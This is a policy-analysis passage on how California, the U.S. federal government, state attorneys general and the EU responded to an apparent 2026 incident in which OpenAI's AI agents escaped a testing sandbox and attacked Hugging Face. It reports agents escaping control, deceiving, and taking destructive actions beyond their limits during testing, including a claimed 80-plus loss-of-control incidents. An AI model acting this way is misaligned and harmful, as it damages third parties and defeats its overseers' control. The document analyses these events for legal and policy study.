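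KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the break-in at Hugging Face, because the attack neither injured anyone nor caused a catastrophe. It also reported that the state's AI law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and the evaluation, ExploitGym, tested hacking.

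Even when a company must report, it reports to the governor's emergency office, not to the public. KQED could find nobody in Sacramento or Washington who knew how often models had escaped at companies that did not disclose it. SB 53 requires only a small part of the shared record of near misses that Arnold and Toner had recommended.

Industry pressure helps explain why SB 53 requires so little. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by SB 53's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security". KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry opposition. Wiener still considers it a strong law.

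Criminal law did not fit the attack either. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would call it espionage, and indictments or sanctions might follow. He had in mind the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who intentionally break into computers, but nobody had intended the July break-in.

### The American order of June 2026

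President Joe Biden imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked them in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). On 2 June 2026, Trump partly reversed course with an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

Under Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release.

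The stated ground was therefore cyberattacks, and another part of the order deals with crimes that people commit using AI, so the order describes the danger mainly as misuse. The threshold would not cover a model that hid its goals from its makers but was bad at hacking, or one that could design a dangerous biological virus but not break into a computer. As with Reagan's directive of 1984, the government gave the National Security Agency a part in handling a danger that security specialists already understood.

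A new product seems to have prompted the order. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Anthropic's Mythos model had caused concern in Washington and Brussels since April. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* also attributes the order to new frontier models. The Hugging Face attack and the resignation at Anthropic came after the order, so neither can have caused it.

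International rivalry better explains why the order was so mild. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to worries about American competitiveness, and America's main competitor in AI is China. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry figures. Both explanations may be right, since competition with China is an obvious argument for lobbyists to make to a president.

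The government soon went further than its order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls this licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Export controls govern which foreign people and countries may receive a technology, so they suit a fear of rivals or foreign criminals much better than a fear that Anthropic might lose control of its own model. But their use is weak evidence of the government's motive, because a government in a hurry may use whatever power it already has.

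### "Entirely foreseeable"

After the July attack, state attorneys general treated OpenAI as a company with a dangerous product, much as the Australian prime minister later would. Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August on behalf of several states. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) called the attack a "data breach" and blamed it on a "complete lack of oversight".

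On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In it, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argued that OpenAI knew its models sometimes take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, but removed their safeguards for testing and put them in an environment they could break out of. He said the company then missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

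Fortune had described agents escaping OpenAI's control, but Bonta attributed the attack to the company itself, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea that people could "pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him comparing AI to a car or a toy, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if it can hurt people.

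Bonta's case against OpenAI relied on California's unfair competition law, for misleading the public, and on public nuisance, a much older doctrine for things that endanger a whole community. He did not bring a negligence claim or sue under SB 53, although in everyday terms he accuses the company of negligence or something worse, since he says it acted "knowingly". Florida's June suit over harm to ChatGPT users, filed before the attack, does include negligence. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists two counts of it among claims of deception and defective products.

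Bonta still had to describe the machines as rogue, because showing that OpenAI should have expected trouble meant showing that its agents really do deceive people and escape. He wrote that the company had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he quoted a warning by current and former employees of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". OpenAI has also warned publicly about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it hard for the company to call the danger unforeseeable. Companies might respond by warning the public less, but they could then be accused of misleading it.

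OpenAI described the cause differently. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri referred to "misaligned model activity" and said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He thus presented the attack as part of an unsolved scientific problem that the whole industry shares. That may be true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company that cannot explain why its agents misbehave can still know that it should watch them.

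The agents used a previously unknown software flaw, so OpenAI could not have predicted their exact route. It could still be faulted for not expecting some kind of escape, and the signs it missed in the preceding weeks strengthen Bonta's case. No court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A court can do both without ruling on the agents' goals or on whether superintelligence is near.

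The suit has also revealed information that SB 53 did not. OpenAI told Bonta's office during his investigation that there had been more than 80 incidents, although he complains that it refused to give details of them all.

### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found these insufficient. Among other things, the office asked developers whether they test models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

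As of 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

Whether the AI Act applies depends largely on how the Commission describes what happened. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents that occurred during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act might then apply to the same events, even if it exempts an escape during a test.

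### Did the descriptions cause the acts?

Events explain the timing of most of these decisions better than changes in how the danger was described do. The White House acted within two months of Mythos's release, and state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI two weeks after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Warnings had less visible effect. The resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown dominated the news in September, but Barmann reported in mid-November that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Two months is a short time for Congress, so this is only weak evidence that the warnings failed.

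Once governments decided to act, their remedies closely matched their descriptions of the danger. Alabama investigated a data breach, and California sued over a nuisance. The descriptions could have shaped the remedies, or officials may have chosen descriptions that fit the laws they enforce. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection and nuisance laws, so they have good reason to describe an attack by AI agents in those terms. The Commission's lawyers have the same reason to look for a faulty risk assessment. Reagan's officials may have done something similar after *WarGames*.

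Elections could plausibly have influenced state attorneys general, but there is little evidence that they did. Most attorneys general are elected, and polls showed strong support for keeping AI under human control. However, Republicans in Alabama and Florida pursued OpenAI, as did Bonta, a Democrat in California, and he sued 13 days after the midterm elections, too late to win votes.

The documented influence on wording is fairly modest. Bletchley's phrase reappeared in a non-binding recital, and Kyle drew on Bengio's report for one sentence of a statement to Parliament. But Newsom vetoed the first California bill and Trump withdrew his first order while the industry was objecting to them, and both measures would have cost companies money or delayed their products. Researchers could learn more by comparing the successive drafts of SB 53 and of Trump's order with lobbyists' requests, because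 a change in a definition would show whether the description of the danger or the opposition to the rule had mattered more.
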